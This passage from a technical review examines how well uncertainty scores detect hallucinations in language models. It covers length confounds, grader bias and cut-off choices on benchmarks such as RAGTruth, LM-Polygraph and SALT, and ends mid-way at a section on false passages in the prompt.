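All the uncertainty scores also did much worse than AlignScore, a trained model that estimates whether one text supports another. AlignScore had the correct answer to compare with and reached an AUROC of 0.90 on PreciseWikiQA. The best uncertainty score averaged 0.75.

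### How much length explains

For Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, response length in tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the uncertainty scores. People labelled RAGTruth, so faulty grading software can't explain this. A longer response has more chances to contain an unsupported passage, and one is enough for the whole response to count as a hallucination. If each sentence had an independent 5% chance of containing an unsupported passage, 40% of ten-sentence responses and 64% of twenty-sentence responses would count as hallucinations. The actual share rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of this model's responses to 85% in the longest fifth.

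This pattern helps sequence probability, which falls as text gets longer, but not perplexity. For Llama 2 13B, AUROC was 0.63 for sequence probability and 0.35 for perplexity.

Agnimo and colleagues then split the responses into five groups of similar length. Within these groups, length predicted hallucination little better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. For Mistral, sequence probability and CCP still had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 in every group. For both Llama models, both scores fell close to chance or below it. Much of sequence probability's apparent success on the Llama responses therefore came from differences in length, which don't fully explain its success on Mistral's.

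Response length can help someone decide which responses to read first, and it takes almost no computation. But if an uncertainty score does no better than a token count, its AUROC is no evidence that it measures uncertainty. On NonExistentRefusal, the token count had an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.85 for CCP and 0.76 for sequence probability. A refusal is probably shorter than an invented description, and a reader can recognise a refusal without any score.

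### The LM-Polygraph benchmark

In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, which covers more familiar tasks, Vashurin and colleagues tested 28 scores on two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, and measured PRR up to 50% rejection. Two of the tasks, multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and school arithmetic (GSM8k), have answers that software can check exactly. AlignScore graded the trivia answers and the news summaries (XSum). AlignScore and COMET, a trained measure of translation quality, each graded the translations.

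These are the PRRs for Mistral. SAR applies TokenSAR's relevance weights to several sampled answers and gives more credit to samples that resemble the others. DegMat, which uses only text, is the average dissimilarity between sampled answers, as measured by an NLI model.

| Score | Trivia | MMLU | GSM8k | Summaries | German–English, COMET | German–English, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
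| Sequence probability | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| CCP | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| DegMat | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| P(True) | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.19 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The probability scores beat the sampling scores on MMLU, as expected. Each multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so sampling gives only a rough estimate of probabilities the model has already computed.

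The last two columns cover the same translations. Perplexity beat DegMat by 0.49 to 0.34 when COMET was the grader, but lost by 0.14 to 0.29 when AlignScore was. One plausible reason for the reversal is that DegMat and AlignScore both use models that judge whether one text supports another, so they may make similar mistakes.

The disagreement was even larger for summaries. The conditional PMI score compares each token's probability with and without the source text. On Stable LM's summaries, its PRR was 0.61 when the grade was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, and 0.04 when the grade was AlignScore. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that ROUGE-L is at fault. But the AlignScore results for summaries are also hard to interpret. The average grade was only 0.03 out of 1 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral, so PRR mostly measures how well the score ranks failed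 summaries against each other.

#### Long and short outputs

Vashurin and colleagues also grouped the outputs of all tasks by length. For outputs of one or two characters, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.71 and DegMat 0.64. For outputs of more than 210 characters, the PRR of sequence probability fell to 0.26, while that of DegMat was 0.63. They therefore recommend sampling methods for longer text.

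The comparison probably overstates DegMat's advantage. With AlignScore as the grader, DegMat's PRR was 0.77 for outputs of 86 to 138 characters, a typical length for the summaries and translations, but it never exceeded 0.31 on any single set of summaries or translations. The translations had average AlignScores of 0.81 to 0.85, and the summaries had averages of 0.03 and 0.07. A score that merely gives summaries more uncertainty than translations would therefore have a high PRR in a mixed group. A detector can get a high pooled AUROC in the same way, by separating easy tasks from hard ones.

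### Turning raw scores into readable confidence

The same benchmark tests four ways of converting raw scores into a confidence between 0 and 1. Linear scaling stretches the scores to fit that range. Quantile scaling sets each output's confidence to the share of calibration examples that were more uncertain. Only the other two methods, binned recalibration and a version of isotonic regression, use grades. This version of isotonic regression joins its steps with sloping lines so that no new ties appear.

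Vashurin and colleagues fitted all four methods on training examples from every task together. The two that use grades, isotonic regression and binning, had lower mean squared error against the actual grades than the other two for almost every score. Isotonic regression hardly affected ranking, changing PRR by at most 0.001 for every score except one, which lost 0.031. Binning changed ranking much more, lowering the PRR of a score that counts distinct meanings among the samples by 0.375 and raising that of P(True) by 0.784. Raw P(True) presumably often rated worse outputs as more certain, which binning can correct but isotonic regression can't because it preserves order.

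Isotonic regression is clearly the better choice for someone who already has a score that ranks well. But the recalibrated confidence predicts an answer's AlignScore rather than whether the answer is true. A confidence of 0.8 in this test means an expected AlignScore of 0.8, so if AlignScore is biased against long answers, the confidence will be too. The mean squared error, like the Brier score, measures separation as well as calibration.

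### HalluScan: good calibration that may be an artefact

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, reports both calibration and ranking, for six methods. None of them uses token probabilities:

- Self-consistency measures how far five sampled answers share the same claims.
- Self-evaluation asks the model to rate each of its claims from 1 to 10.
- Semantic entropy appears in its discrete version, which counts answers.
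- A separate model judges which claims have support.
- An NLI model checks the claims against the supplied text.
- An NLI model checks the claims against retrieved text.

The benchmark has 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-evaluation had the best AUROC, 0.688, followed by self-consistency at 0.638. Semantic entropy had the lowest ECE, 0.083, but ranked answers worse than both, which looks like a real case of good calibration with poor ranking.

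However, Cherif calculated the ECE of 0.083 after inverting the semantic entropy scores. Semantic entropy, the judge and the retrieval method had all tended to give correct answers slightly higher hallucination scores than wrong ones, so Cherif replaced each of their scores $s$ with $1-s$. The paper wrongly says that this does not affect calibration. If 10% of answers are hallucinations and every answer has a hallucination score of 0.1, the ECE is 0, but flipping the scores to 0.9 raises it to 0.8. The inverted semantic entropy score treats agreement among samples as a sign of hallucination, so a user of ordinary semantic entropy should not expect an ECE of 0.083.

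The flip did not help every model either. For the largest, Qwen2.5-3B, flipped semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.307 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Without the flip, it would have been 0.693. Choosing the direction after seeing the labels also keeps a method's overall AUROC from falling below 0.5, so the corrected figures are somewhat too favourable.

The mix of questions is also a problem. About 93% of the 200 answers to TruthfulQA were hallucinations, compared with only 5 of the 200 answers to a set of school science questions. A detector that could tell only which set a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.95 on these 400 answers. The benchmark's best single result, an AUROC of 0.915 for self-consistency with Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA, depends on very few correct answers, since the four models together gave only about 14. The algebra of the Brier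 score is much better evidence than this benchmark that a score can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse.

### Errors that the score and the grader share

Grading errors can do more than add noise. Suppose first that the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, once it is known whether each answer is really correct. Let $A$ be the true AUROC, $a$ the share of answers graded correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share of answers graded wrong that really are correct. Working through the possible pairs gives

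$$A_{\text{graded}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a-b)\bigl(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigr).$$

The factor $a-b$ is the same for every score. If it is positive, such mistakes move all AUROCs towards 0.5 without changing their order, apart from chance variation.

Grading mistakes that correlate with the uncertainty score have a different effect. In the bridge example, suppose the reference answer is "1937". The answer "1937" matches it perfectly. "The bridge opened in 1937" is equally correct, but only one of its five words appears in the reference, so its ROUGE-L grade is 0.33. With a cut-off of 0.5, it counts as wrong. The longer answer also has a lower sequence probability, so the evaluation treats that low probability as having correctly detected an error, even though the answer is right.

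A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, with 30 correct in each group. One score gives every short answer 0.8 and every long answer 0.4. The other ignores length and, in each group, gives high confidence to 20 of the 30 correct answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. The grader marks 15 of the correct long answers as wrong, and these errors don't depend on the second score.

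| Score | True AUROC | AUROC with the biased grader |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Ignores length | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The useless score now outperforms the other one. If the grader had spread its 15 mistakes evenly over short and long answers, the useless score would have stayed at 0.50 and the other at 0.60.

Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025) prove the general version of this argument in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Errors shared by the score and the correctness function bias AUROC systematically, while independent errors do not. They tested seven correctness functions, including word overlap, embedding similarity and model judges, with eight uncertainty methods, and used 450 human-checked samples. The model judges were the least biased by length. Agnimo and colleagues note in their review of this work that a simple length baseline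 can rival more principled methods when the correctness function is biased by length.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in research on hallucination detection. Replacing ROUGE with a model judge, which agreed better with human judgments, lowered the measured performance of some established detectors by up to 45.9%. Simple rules based on response length did about as well as some complex detectors.

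Length can therefore raise an AUROC either because longer responses contain more hallucinations, as they did on RAGTruth, or because the grading metric penalizes length itself, as ROUGE may do. Reporting the AUROC of length alone shows that length matters, but telling which explanation applies requires human or exact labels.

### Where the grader draws the line

Huang and colleagues found that the cut-off used to turn grades into yes-or-no labels for AUROC can determine which uncertainty score performs best. Vashurin and colleagues call the usual cut-offs arbitrary. For example, with four answers graded 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, moving the cut-off can reverse the order of two scores.

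| Score | Grades in order, least confident first | AUROC with cut-off 0.3 | AUROC with cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Second | 0.4, 0.6, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The first score is good at identifying terrible answers and the second at identifying excellent ones, but each cut-off rewards only one of these abilities.

On LongWiki, the number of responses counted as errors can depend heavily on the cut-off. A response's grade is the harmonic mean of the share of its claims that are supported and the number of supported claims divided by 32, the latter capped at 1. Agnimo and colleagues count a grade below 0.5 as an error. A response with ten claims, all supported, gets 0.476 and counts as an error despite containing no hallucination. This strongly affects Llama 2 13B, which made only 19 claims per response on average. Of its 1,999 responses,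 1,729 counted as errors. With a cut-off of 0.3 the number would have been 993, and with 0.7 it would have been 1,973.

The choice of grading measure doesn't always change the order of the scores much. When Agnimo and colleagues graded only by the share of supported claims, and then only by their number, the two orderings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.96.

The definition of an error mattered far more on RAGTruth. Its annotators distinguished passages that contradict the source from passages that add unsupported information. Agnimo and colleagues ranked the scores by PRR separately for each type of error. When one passage with the error was enough to make a response wrong, the correlations between the two rankings were 0.68 to 0.92. When the grade was instead the share of the response free of that error, the correlations were between −0.12 and −0.56, and none of the five best scores for one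 type of error were among the five best for the other. PRR avoids the cut-off, but even with human labels, someone still has to decide whether one false sentence makes a response bad or only slightly worse.

### Model judges and multiple choice

The usual advice is to replace word overlap with a model judge, and the evidence on length supports this, but a judge can share other errors with the model being tested. If both have learned the same misconception, the model will give the false answer a high probability and the judge will mark it correct, which makes the uncertainty score look better than it is. The risk is probably greatest when the judge and the model come from the same family, or when the score is a self-assessment such as P(True).

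Agnimo and colleagues checked their results by replacing the Llama judge with Qwen2.5 72B. The order of the scores hardly changed, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.995 in nine comparisons. They attribute this to the two judges ranking the responses similarly, but that can't explain the result for Mistral's LongWiki responses, where the judges' grades had a correlation of only 0.43 and their error labels agreed for just 72% of responses. They also didn't compare either judge with people, so the stable order shows consistency but not accuracy.

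Vashurin and colleagues used GPT-4 to label claims in biographies, and three people checked some of the labels. GPT-4's labels matched the human judgments on 98% of the 97 English claims checked and on 89% of those in Arabic, Russian and Chinese.

The Russian check is weaker evidence than its 89% agreement suggests, because only 15.6% of the claims in the checked sample were false, and marking every claim as supported would have been right 84% of the time. The sample also seems unrepresentative of the benchmark's claims. With 89% agreement, GPT-4 can have rejected at most about 27% of the sample, but it rejected 58.6% of the Russian claims in the full test. Of the results on these labels, the English ones are the most trustworthy. CCP had the best AUROC in English, Arabic and Russian, between 0.67 and 0.74, and tied with P(True) in Chinese at 0.61.

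Agnimo and colleagues report that Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of correctness function, including the choice of model judge, substantially changes how the methods rank, and proposed averaging over several judges. Averaging reduces the effect of mistakes that the judges make independently, but not of mistakes they share, such as a widespread misconception or a preference for confident prose.

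MCQA-Eval, by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), takes questions from multiple-choice tests and treats each option as if the model had written it as a free answer. The uncertainty method scores each option, and the label of correct or incorrect comes from the answer key. This requires no judge or cut-off, so it avoids length bias from a grader.

The drawback of MCQA-Eval is that the model didn't write the answers. The model might almost never produce an exam-setter's wrong option, which would make that option easier to detect than the model's own errors. An option's wording can also lower its probability whether or not the option is true, as in the HalluEntity biographies. MCQA-Eval is useful for checking whether a result depends on biased grading, but a high AUROC on it doesn't establish that a score will detect the model's own hallucinations.

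### Results that hold with exact or human labels

Some of the cross-task findings also appear on RAGTruth, MMLU or GSM8k, where no model did the grading. One is that no single score is best. On GSM8k, CCP had the highest PRR for Mistral, at 0.53, but HUQ-MD, which combines perplexity with the Mahalanobis distance, had the highest for Stable LM, at 0.50 compared with 0.42 for CCP.

Sequence probability also remains a strong baseline for short answers. On MMLU, it had the highest PRR for Stable LM, at 0.52, and was within 0.01 of the best for Mistral. P(True) did poorly on MMLU too, with PRRs of −0.29 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral, so its weak results on small models don't come from the grading. It is unclear how far these results apply to much larger models, since none of these white-box tests used one.

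The Mahalanobis distance, a density score, did badly on RAGTruth and MMLU, but its PRRs on GSM8k were 0.29 and 0.38. GSM8k answers are exact, so a biased grader can't have produced those PRRs. A density score may still be useful for a task like arithmetic, though it makes a poor default.

The advice to prefer sampling methods for long text has much weaker support. It depends heavily on using AlignScore as the grader. With COMET instead, SAR matched the best probability score on German–English translation for Stable LM and was slightly behind it for Mistral. On RAGTruth, where people labelled long responses, semantic entropy and DegMat had average AUROCs of 0.42 and 0.43. Both are below the chance level of 0.5, which means the methods tended to rate sound responses as more uncertain than hallucinated ones.

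## Tests on tasks whose answers can be checked exactly

A program can check the product of two matrices without a human annotator or a model judge, so a grader's biases can't distort the result. Amit and colleagues built a benchmark called SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target) from tasks like this and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Each question has a long answer with only one correct version, and a program marks every part of the model's response right or wrong. Amit and colleagues calculate that if graders mislabelled a random 10% of outputs, a perfect uncertainty score would appear to have an AUROC of only about 0.90.

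*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) also avoids judges, using 685,000 responses to multiple-choice and arithmetic questions in the natural sciences. The answer key covers only the final answer, so these questions cannot test whether a score finds the error inside a long answer, as SALT can.

### Six tasks, marked part by part

A program generates SALT's questions, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

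| Task | What the model has to write | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 1,934 |
| First-order logic | The truth value of every variable that follows from some formulas | 8,410 |
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 863 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 8,618 |
| DNA translation | The complement of a DNA sequence (A for T, C for G and vice versa) | 28,972 |
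| Words collection | All the words of one kind in a passage, such as animals, in order | 6,000 |

An atom is the smallest part of an answer that means something by itself, and a line is a larger group of atoms. In matrix multiplication, each entry is an atom and each row is a line. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

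A model that writes 48 instead of 50 gets three of the four atoms right but only one of the two lines. Precision is the share of the model's atoms that are correct, here 75%. Amit and colleagues compute each measure separately for each task and then average over the tasks, so the DNA task does not dominate the averages even though it contains more than half of the 54,797 atoms.

Even with exact marking, the evaluation must decide whether a correct item in the wrong position counts as correct. Suppose a passage mentions a lion, a tiger, a bear and a wolf, and the model writes "lion bear wolf". SALT compares atoms position by position, so only "lion" counts as correct. The model may have good reason to be confident about "bear" and "wolf", but the evaluation will count both as confident errors. Amit and colleagues also tried an alignment method that allows gaps and would mark all three words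 correct. It raised precision, especially in the logic task, but they kept strict positions for the main results because a number in the wrong place in a matrix is a mistake.

Models averaged 37.8% precision on the DNA task, compared with 68.0% on code, even though the DNA task only requires swapping letters. This may be partly because each letter must be in the right position, so one skipped letter shifts everything after it.

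### Which scores the closed models could supply

Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models. Nine were closed: two versions of GPT-4o, three of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 nano, and previews of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. They compared eight scores based on token probabilities or entropies with two kinds of self-assessment, P(True) and a confidence the model states as a number. They do not explain how they obtained these scores for the closed models.

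According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.1 accepts requests for log-probabilities only with reasoning effort set to "none", and GPT-5 nano returns an error for any such request. SALT lists both as reasoning models. GPT-5 nano could therefore have supplied only its stated confidence, because P(True) also needs a token probability. GPT-5.1 could have supplied the other scores only with reasoning off. For Gemini 3 Pro, a developer in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had been getting the top five log-probabilities until Google withdrew them. Five alternatives are enough for the probability scores but give only a truncated entropy.

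SALT's findings about token probabilities therefore rest mainly on the open models. Outsiders also can't repeat those tests on OpenAI's newest models, because OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists log-probabilities among the parameters developers must leave out.

### Risky lines are easier to find than wrong atoms

When Amit and colleagues pooled all the answers to a task, the scores were significantly better at ranking lines than at ranking atoms. Within a single answer, AUROC for atoms was mostly between 0.45 and 0.7, so the scores often did little better than guessing. A reader could use them to find a doubtful row of a matrix, but not reliably find the wrong number in that row. ECE varied much less, and on average it was slightly better for atoms than for lines.

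The gap was small for DNA translation and large for words collection. They suggest that strict positions may contribute, but they do not claim a full explanation.

Length could contribute too, because a score can do well by ranking long rows below short ones without detecting any particular mistake, as with whole responses on RAGTruth. In the pooled comparison, long rows also tend to come from larger problems.

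#### The best score and the best mapping

The sum of log-probabilities, which is the logarithm of the sequence probability of one unit of the answer, ranked best for both atoms and lines. For an atom of one token, the sum, the average and the maximum probability all give the same order, so the choice between them matters only for longer units.

The maximum probability had the lowest ECE, by a small margin. This is surprising because it ignores the least probable token. If a model writes "1350" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.40, the maximum is 0.95, but the probability of the whole number is 0.38. Perplexity is listed as the best score for calibration in the appendices, so the order among the leading scores is uncertain. Scores from token probabilities did better than self-assessment on both ranking and calibration.

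The calibration of each score depended heavily on how raw scores were mapped to probabilities. Amit and colleagues fitted a separate mapping for every combination of model, task and prompt style. Binning gave the lowest ECE but made the ranking worse. Standardising the scores and passing them through an S-shaped curve preserves the ranking, but it pulls average confidence to around 0.5 however accurate the model is. This method therefore can't be well calibrated for a model that is right 90% of the time. Binning avoids this problem but needs labelled answers, which SALT provides from the same task.

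### Reasoning improves answers and weakens ranking

Amit and colleagues compared ordinary models with models of the same size and architecture that were trained to reason before answering. They also prompted ordinary models to work step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). They report that reasoning raised precision by 78.2% and improved ECE by 60.8%, but lowered AUROC by 23.3%.

These changes are relative, so a 23.3% drop would take an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.58. The appendix gives much smaller median effects for reasoning models, with ECE improving by about 16% and AUROC dropping by about 5%, which would take 0.75 only to 0.71. Amit and colleagues do not reconcile the two sets of figures. Step-by-step prompting alone lowered AUROC by about 2%. Prompting reasoning models in the same way brought the drop to 11.6% without raising precision further. The size of the decline in ranking is therefore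 less certain than its direction.

One likely cause is that SALT scores only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Suppose a model computes the last entry of the matrix as 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 and gets 48 instead of 50 in its working. It then copies 48 into the final matrix with a probability near 1. Any uncertainty about the calculation would be in the earlier tokens, which SALT ignores.

Experiments on models that answer questions about images fit this explanation. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to make scores based on the answer's token probabilities, including sequence probability, perplexity and mean entropy, worse at ranking answers. Once the reasoning implies an answer, the model concentrates its probability on that answer.

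*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. Both answered the same questions from POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. The answer's entropy had an AUROC of 0.899 for the direct version and 0.492 for the reasoning version.

The reasoning itself still held useful information. Refusing to answer when the output was unclear or the reasoning was long raised accuracy from 71.0% to 93.8%, with the model still answering 62.7% of the questions. Much of that gain could come from length alone. Shorter reasoning is known to be correct more often, so *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) compares every confidence score with reasoning length. It also removes the part of each score that length can predict and computes AUROC from what remains.

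#### Lower AUROC with fewer errors

AUROC can also fall because reasoning removes the errors that were easiest to detect. Suppose an ordinary model writes ten correct atoms with a confidence of 0.9, five wrong ones at 0.3 and five wrong ones at 0.9. Its AUROC is 0.75. Reasoning then corrects the five atoms at 0.3 and raises their confidence to 0.9. AUROC falls to 0.5 because every atom now has the same confidence.

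The reader is still better off with the reasoning model, which provides 20 atoms with five errors. Discarding the five most doubtful atoms from the ordinary model's output leaves only 15, also with five errors. A fall in AUROC makes the remaining errors harder to find, but it doesn't mean that the system as a whole has become less reliable.

The evidence that this happened in SALT is mixed. Across models, AUROC on the six main tasks had no clear relation to precision. On a separate maze task, which only some of the models attempted, the more accurate models were worse at ranking their own steps.

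### Whether reasoning improves calibration by itself

ECE can improve just because a model makes fewer mistakes. If confidence stays at 0.9 while accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, ECE falls from 0.4 to 0.1, although the confidence scores are no better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

Amit and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether this explains the gain from reasoning. The method divides the effect of reasoning on ECE into a part that passes through precision and a part that doesn't. Let $R$ be 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for an ordinary one. Two regressions estimate

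$$\text{precision} = a_0 + a_1 R, \qquad \text{ECE} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{precision} + b_2 R.$$

The effect through precision, called the indirect effect, is $a_1 b_1$. The direct effect is $b_2$, the difference in ECE between reasoning and ordinary models of equal precision.

The indirect effect of reasoning on ECE, through higher precision, was −0.0995 (95% confidence interval −0.151 to −0.058). The direct effect was +0.005 (−0.026 to 0.049). Higher precision therefore accounts for the whole improvement in ECE, with no detectable contribution from reasoning itself.

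The analysis has two weaknesses. A related check included only nine reasoning models, and the interval for the direct effect includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm. The regressions also assume that ECE changes linearly with precision, but Amit and colleagues found a V shape. More accurate models had lower ECE among the 34 with precision below 0.6, but higher ECE among the 16 above 0.6. A straight line fitted to all 50 models is therefore a poor guide to the most accurate ones, whose calibration might worsen as accuracy improves further.

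### How earlier errors affect later ones

Models made more mistakes later in their answers. When 15% of the earlier atoms were wrong, the next atom was right only about half the time. This doesn't prove that the earlier errors caused the later ones, because a hard question can cause both.

To test for a causal effect, Amit and colleagues edited the models' own answers to the DNA task:

1. They chose a target atom in an answer that the model had already written.
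2. They changed some of the atoms before it, either repairing wrong ones or replacing correct ones with random errors.
3. The model wrote the target atom again, with the edited text in front of it.
4. They compared the result with what the same model wrote after the unedited text.

The DNA task suits this experiment because each atom in the answer depends only on the sequence in the prompt. Editing earlier atoms does not change what should come next, so the edits would not affect a model that worked only from the prompt.

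Adding errors lowered the chance of a correct target by an average of 23 percentage points, and repairing errors raised it by 12. The share of correct atoms in the whole answer so far had about twice as much effect as the share in the last ten atoms. Accuracy also fell with length when the share of correct atoms was held constant, but 95% of that drop came within the first 67 atoms. The random errors in this experiment may not act like the errors a model makes naturally.

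The experiment measured whether the target was correct, not how confident the model was. For detection, it matters whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

A separate result suggests that confidence does not fall enough over the course of an answer. The ECE of the raw mean token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start to above 0.5 near the end, while accuracy fell. A late atom with a high probability should therefore count as less certain when earlier atoms look doubtful, the kind of correction that TAD learns. If a checker finds an early mistake, regenerating the rest of the answer is probably safer than replacing that atom alone, because the model wrote the later text with the mistake in its context.

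### Estimators that read the reasoning

If a model's doubt appears in its reasoning, a detector trained on that reasoning might pick it up. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 347,496 responses from six open reasoning models of 4 to 33 billion parameters. The estimators were trained on ten datasets and tested on six others, covering mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. The labels are only partly exact, because a program checked multiple-choice answers against the key but GPT-5-nano graded the open-ended ones.

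The table gives averages over the models and test datasets for some of the estimators.

| Estimator | What it uses | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTIN | The text of the whole response | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| ETTIN-HGA | The same text, with its division into steps | 0.670 | 0.148 |
| GNN-SB-GraphSAGE | Hidden states from each step, in order | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| TLCC | Token-probability statistics from each step | 0.639 | 0.178 |
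| YVCE | The confidence the model states | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| PHSV | A probe applied to one step at a time | 0.598 | 0.197 |

Even the best estimator ranked answers poorly. Statistics from the token probabilities did slightly worse than the text alone, so any extra information they contain about errors was hard to extract or did not carry over to new datasets. More complex networks did not reliably beat simpler ones.

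Across the ten estimators that Khanmohammadi and colleagues summarize, those with better ranking usually had better calibration too, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 between AUROC and ECE. ETTIN-HGA had the lowest ECE, and its AUROC was only 0.002 below the highest. The paper describes its central finding as a persistent trade-off between AUROC and ECE because no estimator was best at both, but these results give little support for that.

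Their preliminary experiments are better evidence of a conflict between ranking and calibration. Tuning estimators for AUROC alone often produced very poor calibration, so they tuned for a weighted mix of AUROC and calibration instead. But this conflict is between settings during training, and recalibration such as Platt scaling can often resolve it afterwards. The loss of ranking in reasoning models in SALT is more serious, because Platt scaling can't restore it.

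### Code judged by tests

Programmers can check generated code by running it. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, counts code as a hallucination if it fails to run or does not do what the prompt asked. Four open models wrote programs for the benchmarks LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, and each benchmark's tests determined which programs were correct. Tests are less reliable than SALT's answers because a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests.

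The study trains probes on the models' hidden states and does not test scores based on token probabilities. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench. The most successful probes used the hidden state of a single token, and selecting tokens by entropy or modelling the whole sequence brought no consistent gain. Probes could transfer to other tasks and kinds of programming, with losses that depended on the setting. The problem remained largely unsolved for real software projects.

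The AUROC of 0.90 is much higher than most results for atoms in SALT, but the two are not comparable. Klassert's figure is for whole programs written for different problems, so a probe can score well partly by detecting which problems are hard. Predicting which lines were faulty in a mixture of correct and incorrect programs was much harder, which is consistent with SALT's gap between lines and atoms.

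The probes did better at locating faulty lines in programs already known to be wrong. In the best setting, the three lines they ranked as most suspicious included a faulty one in 81% of cases. This is less impressive if the programs are short, since three random lines from a ten-line program with one faulty line would include it 30% of the time. The labels for lines are also less certain than those for programs, because Klassert labelled the lines changed by an automatic repair, and there is often more than one way to fix a bug.

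These results suggest a practical division of work: tests identify the broken programs, and the scores tell a programmer where to look first.

### How far these tasks stand for factual hallucination

Every SALT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a wrong matrix entry is a mistake in calculating or copying. Such a mistake is closer to an intrinsic hallucination than to a false birth date recalled from training. Amit and colleagues apply the term only to surplus atoms, such as a fifth entry in a two-by-two matrix, but their confidence tests cover every wrong atom.

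For lines, the ranking of scores on SALT was similar to their ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, with rank correlations of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. Agreement was weak with MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that depends more on knowledge. SALT is therefore a reasonable guide to choosing a score for multi-step calculation, but a poor one for choosing a score to detect false facts.

The closest factual equivalent of an atom is a single claim in a long text. Zhang, Yang and colleagues measure calibration for individual claims in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*. But this requires dividing the text into claims and deciding which are true, and both steps introduce the labelling errors that SALT avoids.

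SALT is easier than factual text in that a low probability can't come from a choice of wording, since the alternatives to "50" in the matrix are wrong numbers and not synonyms. The scores still ranked atoms poorly, so removing uncertainty about wording, as CCP and TokenSAR try to do, would not be enough to find errors in calculation. It may help more with facts, because gaps in knowledge tend to show in the probabilities, whereas a model may assign a high probability to an arithmetic mistake.

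## Experiments on errors made with high confidence

A model can assign a probability near 1 to a factual error, such as a wrong number in a matrix. A score based on that probability will miss the error. Researchers have studied three causes of such errors: an association learned in training, a false passage in the prompt, and wording that makes the model get a question wrong when it can otherwise answer it.

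### Associations learned in training

A model whose training text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". This error comes from a strong learned association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares such errors with guesses, such as an invented birthplace for an obscure person.

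They turned 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, into prompts of this kind for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They sorted the wrong answers by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how much its output probabilities changed. An error counted as "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

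The table gives AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

| Score | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

Token probability was no better than chance on associated errors. The sorting method may exaggerate the contrast, because blocking the name will usually change a concentrated set of probabilities more than a spread-out one. The method therefore probably puts more confident errors in the associated group. It also can't distinguish falsehoods stated in the training text from cases where the model mixed up two true facts.

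Associated errors were more common for well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Among those with the fewest views, the figures were 1% and 94%. Token probability is therefore likely to miss a larger share of errors about well-known subjects than about obscure ones.

### False passages in the prompt

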